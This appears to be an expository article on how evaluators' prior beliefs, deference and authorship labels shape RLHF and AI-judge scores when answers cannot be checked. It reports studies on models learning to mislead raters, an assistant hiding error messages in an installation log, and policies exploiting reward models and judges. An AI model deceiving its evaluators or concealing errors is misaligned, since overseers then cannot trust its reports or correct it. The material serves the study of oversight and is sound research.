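# How evaluators' prior beliefs shape AI training when answers cannot be verified

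## What an evaluator does when an answer cannot be checked

Developers train language models partly by having an evaluator, either a human rater or a second language model acting as an AI judge, score their answers. Training then makes high-scoring answers more common. This works well when the evaluator can tell right answers from wrong ones. Often the evaluator cannot, but has to give a score anyway. The score then depends on what the evaluator already believed about the subject, the model, or what good answers look like. Statisticians call such a belief a prior.

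Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, had 35 freelance raters judge answers they could not fully check, to test whether training makes wrong answers more convincing. Each rater gets a passage of about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), a question about it, two possible answers, and a model's output that argues for one of them. The rater has three minutes, too little time to read the whole passage at an ordinary pace. The rater then states a confidence that the output is correct (0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%), and the researchers count anything above 50% as approval. Three to five people with no time limit had already settled the correct answer, but the rater does not have time to work it out the same way.

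### From verdicts to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's judgments of a model's answers to train the model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard procedure. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on good answers that people have written, so that it follows instructions. They then collect two or more outputs for the same prompt and ask a rater which is better. In one pair from a public dataset, the prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers Jacob Zuma. The other answers Cyril Ramaphosa, and adds that political positions change and that the user should consult a recent source. The rater preferred the second answer. The prompt, the answers and the choice don't show whether the rater looked the name up, already knew it, or liked the careful tone.

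From many such choices developers fit a reward model, a network that gives one number, r, to an output y for a prompt x. The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry–Luce model:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two outputs with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and an output whose reward is higher by 2 has about an 88% chance. These probabilities depend only on the difference between the rewards, so adding a constant to every reward doesn't change them. Fitting the reward model means finding the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable.

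The last step updates the policy, which is the name for the model in training, seen as a rule for choosing outputs. An algorithm adjusts it to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average reward. The second is a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), which measures how far the output probabilities of the policy π have moved from those of the starting model π_ref. The coefficient τ sets the strength of the penalty. Developers add the penalty because the reward model only approximates what people want, and without it the policy may exploit the reward model's weaknesses instead of improving. In production, developers repeat this loop with fresh comparisons, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

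An AI judge can replace the rater by supplying the comparisons that train the reward model. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, for example, a language model reads a prompt, two outputs and some written principles, and picks the output that better fits the principles. Developers can also skip the reward model and use the judge's score as the reward. Wang (2026) did this in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* with small models solving school arithmetic.

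Much of the appeal of AI feedback is its low cost. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, estimates that one human comparison costs a dollar or more and one AI comparison costs less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human data has high noise and low bias, while AI data has low noise and high bias. This rule looks doubtful for answers that raters cannot check, because raters who share a mistaken belief err in the same direction, and hiring more of them does not average out the error.

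### Correctness, verdict and proxy

Discussions of RLHF use "reward" for three different quantities, which Wen and colleagues distinguish. The first is true correctness, which developers want the policy to achieve. Establishing it usually takes experts with no time limit, which is too expensive for training at scale. The second is the human verdict, which developers can collect, typically from one person in a hurry. The third is the training proxy, the cheap automatic score that the policy learns from, such as the output of a reward model. It inherits the weaknesses of the human verdicts it is based on.

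The same study included a programming task, in which a program counted as correct if it passed all of a problem's unit tests, 34 on average. Each test runs the program on a given input and compares the result with the right one. In a pilot, raters wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers built a proxy that rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. This proxy correlated with the raters' verdicts at 0.59, almost as closely as raters correlated with each other (0.63). True correctness correlated with the verdicts at 0.49. A policy that maximises such a proxy learns to satisfy the rater, and it learns to write correct programs only to the extent that those are the programs that satisfy the rater.

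When an AI judge's score is used as the reward, the judge's verdict on a solution is also the training proxy for correctness. One of Wang's problems asks how many pictures three people drew in total. The policy's solution correctly found the individual counts of 5, 8 and 28, but added them up to 31 instead of 41. The judge, which saw the problem and the solution but no answer key, scored the solution 0.82 and accepted it.

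### Why checking fails

Verification means checking that an output is correct by a method that does not depend on how the output looks. Examples are redoing the sum 5 + 8 + 28 and running a program on inputs with known results.

Evaluators don't have time to do this in the three-minute reading task, and people who give public feedback often spend even less time. According to Wen and colleagues, much of that feedback comes from untrained, anonymous users who spend about a minute. Rating forms also require an answer. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite survey research in which the pattern of responses changed dramatically once people could choose "I don't know". They are mostly concerned with value judgements, such as whether a reply is harmful, on which a rater may have no opinion. A rater who has no idea whether a factual answer is true is in a similar position, except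 that their rating can be factually wrong.

Some evaluators have enough time to check an answer but lack the expertise. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) compared AI judges with human graders on human-written mathematical solutions. Two human graders gave the same score 82% of the time and never disagreed severely. The AI judges' scores were much further from the human scores, with failure rates of 41.1% for GPT-5.2 and 48.7% for DeepSeek-V3.2. In 31.3% of the disagreements that the researchers classified, the judge was too lenient about gaps in the logic and seemed to accept solutions that were roughly correct.

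In other cases the evaluator never sees the relevant work. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI assistant that installs graphics drivers by typing commands and can hide error messages from the user. A user who finds no errors in the log cannot tell whether the installation succeeded or whether it failed and the assistant hid the error. More expertise would not help, because the evidence is missing from the log. Users who rate a chatbot's answer without seeing the web pages it consulted have the same problem.

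Judges are less accurate when they lack source material. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a judge with neither the relevant knowledge nor a reference answer reached a balanced accuracy of 0.645 on 500 pairs. (Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on right and wrong answers, so guessing scores 0.5.) The judge reached 0.852 when given the relevant knowledge, and 0.919 when given the reference answer instead. Part of that last score comes from simple matching, since a correct answer repeats the reference.

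A reference can also be incomplete. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports on 26 answers that human annotators found factually correct but that counted as wrong under the dataset's reference answers. Judges with only the references gave these answers mean scores of 0.291 to 0.339, while judges with retrieved facts gave them 0.645 to 0.780.

### What is left when nothing can be checked

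Bayes' rule gives the belief that an evaluator ought to end up with. In its odds form it reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the chance that the output is right divided by the chance that it is wrong, before the evaluator examines it. The likelihood ratio for a feature of the output is the share of right outputs that have the feature divided by the share of wrong outputs that have it.

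Suppose the rater with the long passage starts out 80% confident that the model is right, so the prior odds are 0.8 / 0.2, or 4 to 1. The output contains a persuasive quotation. If 60% of right outputs and 60% of wrong outputs contain one, the likelihood ratio is 1. The posterior odds are then 4 × 1 = 4, so after three minutes on the argument the rater is still 80% confident. Under the 50% rule they approve the output, and they would have approved a wrong output with the same sort of quotation just as readily. Lowering their confidence below 50% would take a likelihood ratio under 1/4, meaning a feature more than four times as common in wrong outputs as in right ones. A quotation that isn't in the passage might be such a feature, but the rater would have to check the passage for it.

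Nobody supposes that raters actually calculate with Bayes' rule. Lang and colleagues model the user with the silent log as holding a belief about what really happened, and they allow that belief to be any probability distribution. One way the user could arrive at it is to start with a prior about how the assistant tends to behave and update by Bayes' rule. The rule is still useful as a standard for comparison because it separates the evaluator's prior beliefs from what the output contributed.

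### Claim, source and appearance

People use the word "prior" for several beliefs that can vary independently. One is a belief about how likely a claim is to be true, regardless of who makes it. For an AI judge, "belief" here can just mean the answer the judge would give if asked. The survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) describes a judge comparing two answers about COVID-19. If the judge's training data predates the latest guidelines, it may rate the outdated answer above the current one.

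A rater's belief about the source can affect their judgement even on a topic they know nothing about. A rater who has watched a model answer twenty questions correctly will assume at first that its next answer is probably right. In the silent log example, the user has little besides this kind of belief to go on.

An evaluator's beliefs about the claim and its source set the prior odds in Bayes' rule, while beliefs about how right and wrong outputs look set the likelihood ratio the evaluator applies, which may differ from the true one. Suppose again that a quotation is equally common in right and wrong outputs, so its presence is no evidence either way. A rater who thinks right outputs contain quotations three times as often will still move from odds of 4 to 1 to odds of 12 to 1, or 92% confidence. Something like this may have happened with the picture-drawing problem, where every line of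 the solution was correct except the last. Wang writes that a judge who sees only the candidate answer scores "plausibility, not correctness".

These beliefs can conflict, and *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) shows one possible outcome. The researchers gave AI judges a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and told them to mark the candidate by the reference. In some trials they had replaced the reference with a false one. For a question about goalkeepers, for example, they might replace Gianluigi Buffon with Joyce John II, who never played football, and pair this reference with a candidate answer that also named Joyce John II. The judge then has reason to mark the candidate correct, because it exactly matches an authoritative answer key, but also reason to mark it incorrect, because of what the judge has learned about goalkeepers.

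On science questions with randomly swapped references, GPT-4o's accuracy at grading answers against the reference fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. Across the judges, the drop was especially severe when the candidate answer agreed with the false reference, which suggests that the judges' beliefs about the claim overrode the reference. The drop nearly disappeared when the swapped reference matched the judge's own answer, so the judges were able to follow the procedure. Refusing to endorse a false reference is understandable, but these judges failed at their assigned task, which was to grade against the reference they were given.

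Lee and colleagues conclude that the weakness affects all the judges they tested and does not shrink with model size, but their figures are less uniform. On the same science questions, GPT-5 fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. A version of Qwen-3-30B that reasons before it answers lost 13.8 percentage points, while the ordinary version lost 49.3. Newer judges may well defer to a reference more reliably, but these trials did not test whether they do better without one.

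### Trust, suspicion and strictness

An evaluator with a trusting prior thinks an unchecked output, or an unexplained silence, is probably fine. An evaluator with a suspicious prior thinks it probably hides a fault. When an installation log contains no errors, a trusting user infers that the installation was clean and a suspicious user infers that a failure was concealed, and either may be right.

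Strictness is how confident an evaluator must be before approving an output, which is separate from the evaluator's prior. In the reading task, the threshold was 50%. A trusting rater who is 80% confident will reject an output if they require 90%, while a suspicious rater who is 30% confident will approve it if they require only 25%. When the likelihood ratio is 1, raising the threshold past the prior only switches the evaluator from approving everything to rejecting everything.

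We therefore cannot tell which prior an evaluator holds from a record of approvals and rejections. Asking for confidence levels is of limited help, because people respond to how they are paid. In the programming task, Wen and colleagues paid $9 for a correct decision at full confidence, $4 for a correct one at 75%, and $2 for "unsure"; a wrong decision earned $2 at 75% confidence and $1 at full confidence. A rater who was 60% sure could expect $5.80 by claiming certainty, $3.20 by claiming 75%, and $2 by admitting doubt. The researchers wanted to discourage answers of 50%, and they warn against treating the stated confidences as true probabilities.

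## Evidence that evaluators fall back on what they expect

Psychologists studied how people's beliefs affect their judgement of evidence long before language models existed. Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two invented studies, one finding that it deters murder and the other that it doesn't. Each side thought the study that agreed with it was better conducted, although the researchers varied which method went with which finding. Mahoney (1977), in *Publication Prejudices*, sent journal reviewers versions of a manuscript that had the same methods but different results. Reviewers rated the methods lower when the results went against their theoretical views.

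*The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality* (Koehler, 1993) found the same tendency in practising scientists, but its analysis with Bayes' rule suggested that the tendency may be defensible. If someone has good grounds for thinking a claim false, a study that supports the claim is more likely to contain a mistake. A rater who knows that a model is usually right can defend trusting its next answer in the same way. The worry for AI training is that raters may keep trusting the answer even after a serious attempt to check it.

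### Twenty minutes of research per question

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested this with 106 freelancers in the UK. Over several weeks, each answered 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language that few people speak. Participants first gave the probability that each of a question's two possible answers was right. They then saw an answer from GPT-4, which the researchers described as "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and gave their probabilities again. Finally, they researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI tools, and gave their probabilities a third time. GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions, or 75%.

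Half the participants also received research guidelines, a list of six questions that GPT-4 wrote to help people check its answer. The guidelines made no significant difference. Participants who had them got 73% of the questions right, compared with 74% for those who didn't (p = 0.19, meaning that a gap at least this large would turn up about one time in five if the guidelines did nothing). In the first wave of 67 people, the guidelines group did slightly worse, 72% against 74%, but this did not recur in the second wave. The guidelines were mediocre. For the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts judged that only 39% of the guideline questions were likely to steer a non-expert towards the right answer.

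Participants could have scored 75% by agreeing with GPT-4 every time. Instead they each spent about 16 hours on research and scored slightly less.

Participants' research also made them more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. A common reason they gave in their written explanations was that nothing they found contradicted the answer. One participant gave this reason for trusting a wrong answer and added that they could have put 100% on it. Another, who struggled with a legal question that GPT-4 had answered incorrectly, wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

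Finding no contradiction is evidence that an answer is right, but its strength depends on how often the participant would find one if the answer were wrong. Suppose 20 minutes of research turns up a contradiction for 30% of wrong answers and, through some misunderstanding, for 5% of right ones. Finding nothing then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.70, or about 1.36, in favor of the answer being right. A participant who starts out 75% confident in the answer should move to about 80% after finding nothing, or drop to about 33% after finding a contradiction.

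It can therefore be reasonable to become more confident in a single wrong answer, but average confidence across many wrong answers should not rise. In the example, 70% of participants facing a wrong answer would go from 75% confidence to 80%, and the other 30% would fall to 33%, bringing the average down to 66%. Whatever the exact numbers, anyone who judges the likelihood ratios correctly will, on average, lose confidence in wrong answers or at worst stay where they were. The participants' average confidence in wrong answers went up, so they must have treated what they found, or failed to find, as stronger support than it was.

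Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that fits what one already believes. They may be right, but participants could also have searched fairly and then read too much into finding nothing. Every participant saw GPT-4's answer before researching the question. A group that did the research without seeing the answer would have helped separate these explanations.

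The participants' odds on GPT-4's answer rose by a factor about twice as large when the answer was right as when it was wrong. They had therefore picked up some real information, but not enough to overcome starting odds of 3 to 1. The guidelines did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Participants who had the guidelines moved towards GPT-4's wrong answers as much as the others did, and moved less towards its right answers.

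Participants' odds on the correct answer roughly tripled between the first and last estimates, but this may not reflect learning. GPT-4 was right three times out of four, so a participant who simply became more confident in everything it wrote would show the same kind of gain.

The participants were laypeople answering two-option questions in specialist fields. Recchia and colleagues caution that the bias may be weaker when judges can check answers more easily, for example when they are experts.

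### Answer it yourself or defer

Bowman and colleagues (2022) reported more encouraging results in an earlier, much-cited study, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. People who could chat with a language model answered hard questions better than either the people or the model did alone. Bowman and colleagues suggested that techniques such as cross-examining the model had contributed.

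Recchia and colleagues reexamined the transcripts. One of the two question sets was MMLU, a multiple-choice test of factual knowledge. On these questions, participants who ended up with the right answer had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who ended up with a wrong answer. Accuracy was highest when participants sent no messages at all, and each extra message was associated with a 7% fall in the odds of a correct answer. The same pattern appeared in a replication with a stronger model. If cross-examination had produced the gains, one would expect longer conversations to end in correct answers more often.

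The gains could come from a much simpler strategy, in which people answer the questions they know and go along with the model on the rest. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30% of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest, while a model gets 70% right, both on the questions the person knows and on the others. Alone, the person scores 30% plus a quarter of the remaining 70%, or 47.5%. If they use the model's answers instead of guessing, they score 30% plus 70% of the remaining 70%, or 79%. The pair beats both the person and the model, although the person catches none of the model's errors on questions they couldn't already answer.

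The transcripts fit this explanation but don't prove it. People presumably ask the model more about questions they find hard, and they would get more of those wrong however well they questioned it. Recchia and colleagues claim only that the strategy may explain some of the gains. The strategy also doesn't help on the other question set, QuALITY, because participants had no time to finish the long stories it asks about and so didn't know the answers in advance. Conversation length made no significant difference to accuracy there, and any gains from using the model need another explanation.

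*Confirmation bias* (2025), the extended version of Recchia and colleagues' paper, describes in detail an experiment they ran with 192 people before their main study. Each person answered four hard two-option questions and could question a chatbot freely before giving a final answer. The researchers had already recorded the model's answers and chose the questions so that it was right on exactly three of each person's four. Half the people first read the model's arguments for both options, because older psychological research had found that considering the alternative reduces confirmation bias.

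People who read both arguments scored 73%, not significantly different from the model's 75%. People who did not read them scored 69%, significantly below the model. The arguments made people less inclined to follow the model and more accurate on the questions it had got wrong. But overall accuracy did not improve significantly, because following the model less also lowers accuracy on the questions it gets right.

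### When deferring makes sense

Whether it is rational to defer to the model depends on the purpose of the verdict. A person who only wants the right answer should defer whenever the model is more likely to be right than they are. Experiments on human–AI teams mostly support this. Recchia and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in which teams typically did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the people. When the people were better, teams did better than either alone.

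To train the model, a developer needs the evaluator to separate right answers from wrong ones. An evaluator who always defers approves everything, so every output earns the same reward. In the training objective from the previous section, the average reward is then the same for every policy, and only the penalty for moving away from the starting model differs between policies. Training therefore cannot improve the model, even though the evaluator's verdicts are 75% accurate.

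The 192 people with the chatbot illustrate the difference. The model had answered 192 of their questions wrongly and 576 correctly. People ended up with the correct answer on 72 of the 192, and their overall scores imply that they abandoned the correct answer on roughly 100 of the 576. They therefore rejected about 38% of wrong answers and 18% of right ones. They would have scored higher by always accepting the model's answers, but their rejections were still informative because they rejected wrong answers about twice as often as right ones.

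Good questioning accounts for only part of this. In 40 of the 72 cases, people drew contradictions out of the chatbot or pieced the answer together from several replies. In another 20, the chatbot gave the right answer, though it had not when the researchers first recorded its answers. The remaining 12 included slips, lucky guesses and one person who broke the rules by looking up the answer.

An evaluator's accuracy can also rise without the evaluator getting better at checking answers. If the model improves until it is right 90% of the time, an evaluator who always accepts its answers will be 90% accurate and still catch none of its errors.

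### What raters believe about the system

Recchia and colleagues told their participants roughly how reliable the model was. Raters often have to form their own impression of a system, and that impression can change their verdicts even when neither of the outputs they are comparing contains a mistake. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, showed people 15 pairs of videos of a simulated self-driving car. One video in each pair showed faster driving and the other more cautious driving, all of it legal. Beforehand, some people had watched the car overtake safely, some had watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group had watched neither.

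People who had seen the crash favoured cautious driving more than people who had seen the safe overtaking (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the control group. The analysis covers only 138 of the 259 participants, and only the answers they were extremely confident in. Watching a crash might change how confident people feel, so leaving out the less confident answers could have distorted the comparison.

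Dandekar and colleagues argue that raters are right to consider what a system can do. A short road along a cliff is the better route for a car that steers perfectly and a terrible one for a car that doesn't. They model the rater's choice between two clips, a and b, as

P(a preferred to b) = σ(α · (A_belief(a) − A_belief(b)))

Here σ is the same function as in the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, and α sets how consistently the rater picks the clip they value more. A_belief adds up how good the actions in a clip are, assuming the car afterwards drives as the rater imagines.

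A simple example shows how a rater's wrong belief can make an agent worse. A safe action is worth 0, and after a risky action the agent either gains 10 or loses 10. A rater who thinks the agent will succeed 80% of the time values the risky action at 6 and prefers it. If the agent actually succeeds 30% of the time, the risky action is worth −4, so training on the rater's preference teaches the agent to choose the worse action.

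In simulations of an agent crossing a grid next to cliffs, simulated raters with correct beliefs about how erratically the agent moves gave the best results at three of the four noise levels tested. At the other level, where 10% of choices were random, a rater who assumed perfect control did better than one with the correct belief (an average return of 3.11 against 1.47).

Some raters may have no settled belief to fall back on. Ghafouri and colleagues compared ratings that the same person had given to the same or nearly the same material on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, a dataset of ratings of chatbot replies, 136 of 683 pairs of ratings differed by at least 15 points. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, 240 of 673 pairs did. One person rated a chatbot's routine reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another rated the harm of two similar requests for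 help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and 0.

A stable prior would not produce ratings like these, since it would push the same person in the same direction each time. Ghafouri and colleagues think that people often make up such judgements on the spot, from whatever the wording brings to mind. They report that the inconsistencies persist among raters who pass attention checks, which counts against the simpler explanation of inattention. They also found that the errors don't just cancel out, because more inconsistent raters tended to see less harm. Removing those raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The evidence concerns values and harm more than facts, so it doesn't show how often raters improvise when they can't judge a factual answer.

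### AI judges without the answer

AI judges also struggle when they don't know the answer to the question they are marking. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, had people label whether language models' answers were correct, then compared those labels with AI judges' verdicts. The judges agreed with people less often on questions the judges could not answer correctly themselves. A high overall agreement rate can hide this weakness if the judge knows most of the answers.

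AI judges can agree closely with human graders when the correct answer is available. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), two researchers marked GPT-4o's answers to questions about statutes with access to the official answers and the relevant legal documents. An AI judge's verdicts matched theirs 88.3% of the time. Most disagreements arose because the judge was stricter. It rejected 15% of the answers that the researchers accepted and accepted about 3% of those they rejected. By contrast, *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports that AI grading of a Polish legal qualifying exam differed substantially from the marks of experienced examiners.

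A judge may rely on reference material even where it is incomplete. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) asked AI judges to spot answers that cited an outdated technical standard for the internet. They showed the judges the titles, dates and abstracts of the old standard and its replacement, but cut any sentence in the abstracts that said one had replaced the other. In most conditions, they also showed the judges a line from a record of replacements. When the record was correct, the judges caught 47 or 48 of the 48 faulty answers.

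The researchers then deleted half the entries from the record, so it listed 24 replaced standards as still in force. The table shows how many of these 24 faulty answers each judge caught for each way the researchers presented the record.

| Judge | No record | "In force" | "No replacement recorded" | Unverified note | Warning that the record is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
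| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Every judge caught more errors with no record at all than with the incomplete one. The result was the same when the researchers deleted a different random half of the entries, but the two halves overlapped, and the whole test covers only 36 distinct replacements in one collection of documents. The most telling results are in the "no replacement recorded" column. That statement was true, but the judges still behaved as if a missing entry meant the standard was current, as they would if they already expected the record to be complete.

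The judges had good reason to trust the record, since a correct one prevented false alarms. The researchers also included correct answers citing standards that a newer document had updated but not replaced. Without a record, GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged 8 of 48 such answers and Gemini 6 of 48, and with a correct record neither flagged any. When the researchers warned that the record was incomplete, the false alarms returned to 8 and 6. The warning seems to have made these judges rely on the documents alone again. If they had weighed the record against the documents case by case, they could have caught the missed errors with fewer false alarms.

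These results seem to conflict with those of Lee and colleagues, whose judges often ignored a false reference answer. The strength of the judge's prior belief may explain the difference. A judge that has learned a good deal about Gianluigi Buffon has a strong belief to weigh against a false reference answer. Its belief is much weaker when it has to infer from two abstracts that one standard replaced another, so a line that reads "in force" can outweigh it.

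The judges raised no objection to most of the faulty answers they missed, so it is unclear whether they had noticed the conflict between the record and the documents. Shah and colleagues therefore added an option for reporting such a conflict. Gemini used it on 14 of the 24 faulty answers, Gemma on three, GPT-5.5 on two and Claude on none. At least for Gemini, many of the silent approvals occurred because the original form had no place to report the conflict. The other judges' written explanations may not reliably show whether they noticed it, because Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) found in *Faithful or Fabricated?* that AI judges' explanations can shift along with their verdicts when only the label on a text changes.

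## The same text under different source labels

Good sources tend to produce good work, so a high score for a trusted model's answer could reflect either the quality of the answer or the evaluator's trust in the model. Label experiments separate the two by keeping the text fixed and changing only its stated author. If researchers assign the labels at random and the average verdicts differ between labels, the labels caused the difference.

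Some label effects are justified, since some authors are more reliable than others. A label can also do more than set the prior odds. People may read less carefully when they trust the author, or they may value human work for its own sake.

### Literary style

Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, took 30 passages from *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book in which the French writer Raymond Queneau retells one trivial story in 99 styles. They had GPT-4 write its own version of each passage, then asked 556 people and 13 AI models which version better matched the intended style. Some evaluators saw no authors' names, some saw true labels, and some saw swapped labels that credited GPT-4's version to Queneau. The table shows how often evaluators chose GPT-4's version.

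| Evaluators | No labels | True labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% |
| AI judges | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% |

Swapping the labels moved people's choices by 13.7 percentage points and the AI judges' choices by 34.3. All 13 models favoured the human label. Queneau is a famous author, so the researchers reran the AI judges with the plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", and again with a label that credited an "award-winning AI". The bias was about as large each time. They did not repeat this check with people, so Queneau's name may partly explain people's preference.

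In a second experiment, 14 models compared Queneau's passages with versions by all 14 models and explained each choice. Swapping the labels reversed the choice in 32.5% of 5,846 pairs of judgements, and the explanations changed to match. One model, shown the true labels, praised the phonetic spelling in Queneau's Cockney passage for its "deep commitment" to the accent, while another, shown swapped labels, called the same passage "nearly incomprehensible".

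Most of these exercises have no right answer, but the lipogram can be checked because it must avoid a chosen letter, in this case "e". The English translation of Queneau's passage never uses the letter, while GPT-4's version uses it nine times. AI judges still chose GPT-4's version in 11 of 38 runs with true labels and in 23 of 36 with swapped labels. One judge, GPT-4o Mini, credited GPT-4's version with "effectively omitting the letter 'e'". Language models are known to be poor at tasks that involve individual letters, so these judges may have been almost unable to check a rule that any patient person could.

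The lipogram showed the opposite pattern, with fewer people choosing the faulty version when it carried Queneau's name (6 of 33) than when the labels were true (12 of 31). Haverals and Martin think people judged by the lipogram's rule whatever the label. That would explain why people showed no preference for the human label, but not why the preference reversed. With so few people, the reversal could easily be chance.

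### Fiction, advice and news

Other experiments on people have found smaller effects or none. Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, gave each participant one of two very short stories by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They credited the story to "J. Taylor, an American short fiction writer" or to Claude, or named no author. They preregistered their hypotheses, and their main analysis covers the 254 people who passed memory checks on the author and the story. Average ratings on a 7-point scale were 4.72 with the human label, 4.52 with the AI label and 4.37 with no label, and the differences were not statistically significant.

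The participants noticed the label, since they estimated that the story took about 148 minutes to write when it was credited to J. Taylor and 6 minutes when it was credited to Claude. Participants with a low opinion of AI were less willing to recommend the story when it carried Claude's name, while those with a high opinion of AI showed no such difference.

This null result doesn't rule out a modest penalty for AI authorship. The gap between the human and AI labels is about 0.14 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.17 to 0.45. Todasco and Cesare note that their sample was large enough to detect only medium-sized effects.

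That interval includes the effect that Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) found for relationship advice in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*. Participants rated advice to a friend facing a breakup, half of it written by people and half by GPT-4. In the second of two experiments, 500 people gave the advice an average of 3.91 out of 5 when they believed a person had written it and 3.60 when they believed an AI had, a difference of 0.26 standard deviations (Cohen's d = −0.26). They preferred GPT-4's advice whatever its label, and this effect of the true author was about twice as large as the effect of the believed author.

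The first experiment, with 641 people, found no significant effect of the label on overall quality (p = 0.038, against a preset threshold of 0.01). Nearly a third of the original participants had failed to recall their instructions, including who had supposedly written the advice. For the second experiment, Festor and colleagues repeated the label on every page, so the two results may differ mainly because more people noticed it.

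Enjoyment of a story or satisfaction with advice is a matter of taste, but a rater can be wrong about whether a text is accurate. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) asked 3,861 British adults to rate the accuracy of a mock BBC article on universal basic income. For half of them, the article ended with a statement that ChatGPT had generated it. The statement lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a 5-point scale.

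The researchers had also given half the participants a short explanation of generative AI beforehand. They expected this to make the label more damaging, but it had the opposite effect. The results imply that the label lowered the article's score by roughly 0.24 points among people who had not read the explanation and 0.08 among those who had. Wang and colleagues suggest that the explanation made AI writing seem more normal.

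Each participant read a single article, and the researchers did not compare true articles with false ones. They therefore can't tell whether the label lowered ratings by making people better at recognising errors or just less willing to believe what they read.

### Sound and faulty arguments

To separate those possibilities, researchers need texts of known quality. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) showed 32 comments on news articles to 505 people. Half of the comments contained a logical fallacy, such as defending a practice only because it is traditional. Each participant saw either the same source label on every comment or no labels, and rated how logical each comment was on a 5-point scale.

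| Stated author | Average rating of fallacious comments |
|---|---|
| Human | 3.35 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| No label | 2.40 |

Sound comments averaged about 3.84, with little difference between labels. The human labels therefore led people to accept more bad arguments but barely changed their ratings of good ones. People were about as critical of a supposed AI as of an unnamed author, so the bias in this experiment looks more like trust in humans than distrust of AI.

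Reduced checking by people who trusted the author is a likelier explanation for this pattern than a change in prior odds alone. People spent about 25 minutes on the comments when the label put a human first, compared with about 28 minutes otherwise. Someone who assumes a comment is sound and barely examines it will rate a fallacious comment almost the same as a sound one. If only the prior odds had changed, ratings of sound comments should have gone up too, because under Bayes' rule better prior odds raise the posterior odds for every comment by the same factor. At 3.84 out of 5, those ratings had room to rise.

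Nahar and colleagues gave the same comments and labels to GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and no two labels produced significantly different ratings. By contrast, Haverals and Martin's AI judges of literary style were far more biased than people. The task may explain the difference, since a comment's logic can be checked from the text, while literary style leaves more room for opinion. The format may matter too. Haverals and Martin's judges had to choose between two texts with opposing labels, so even a slight preference for human authors could decide a close comparison. Several of their judges were also older models.

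Labels can, however, affect how much AI judges trust a text. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) cites an experiment in which both people and AI judges trusted identical content more when the label attributed it to a human author.

### One document, six filenames

Whether a label raises or lowers a score can also depend on the judge and the document. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) asked three AI judges to score the writing quality of four documents, which he had written without AI, from 0 to 10. The filename either gave no author or named Sergey (his own first name), Chen, ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Each judge scored every combination of document and filename 152 times.

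GPT-6.1 Sol scored files with an AI's name 0.09 points lower, on average, than the baseline, which is the average of files with the name "Sergey" and files with no name. Gemini 4 Argon scored them 0.20 points lower, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored them 0.12 points higher. Claude's apparent preference for AI authors comes from the unnamed files in the baseline. It scored files with an AI's name and files with Sergey's about equally, and both roughly a quarter of a point higher than files with no name.

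Averages also hide larger effects in opposite directions. Claude scored a book extract 0.56 points lower under its own name than under a rival model's name, but scored an exam answer 0.75 points higher. Gemini scored the exam answer 0.24 points higher under Chen's name than under Sergey's, but the book extract 0.35 points lower. A developer who tested for bias with a single document could easily draw the wrong conclusion, and one who looked only at the average might miss the bias.

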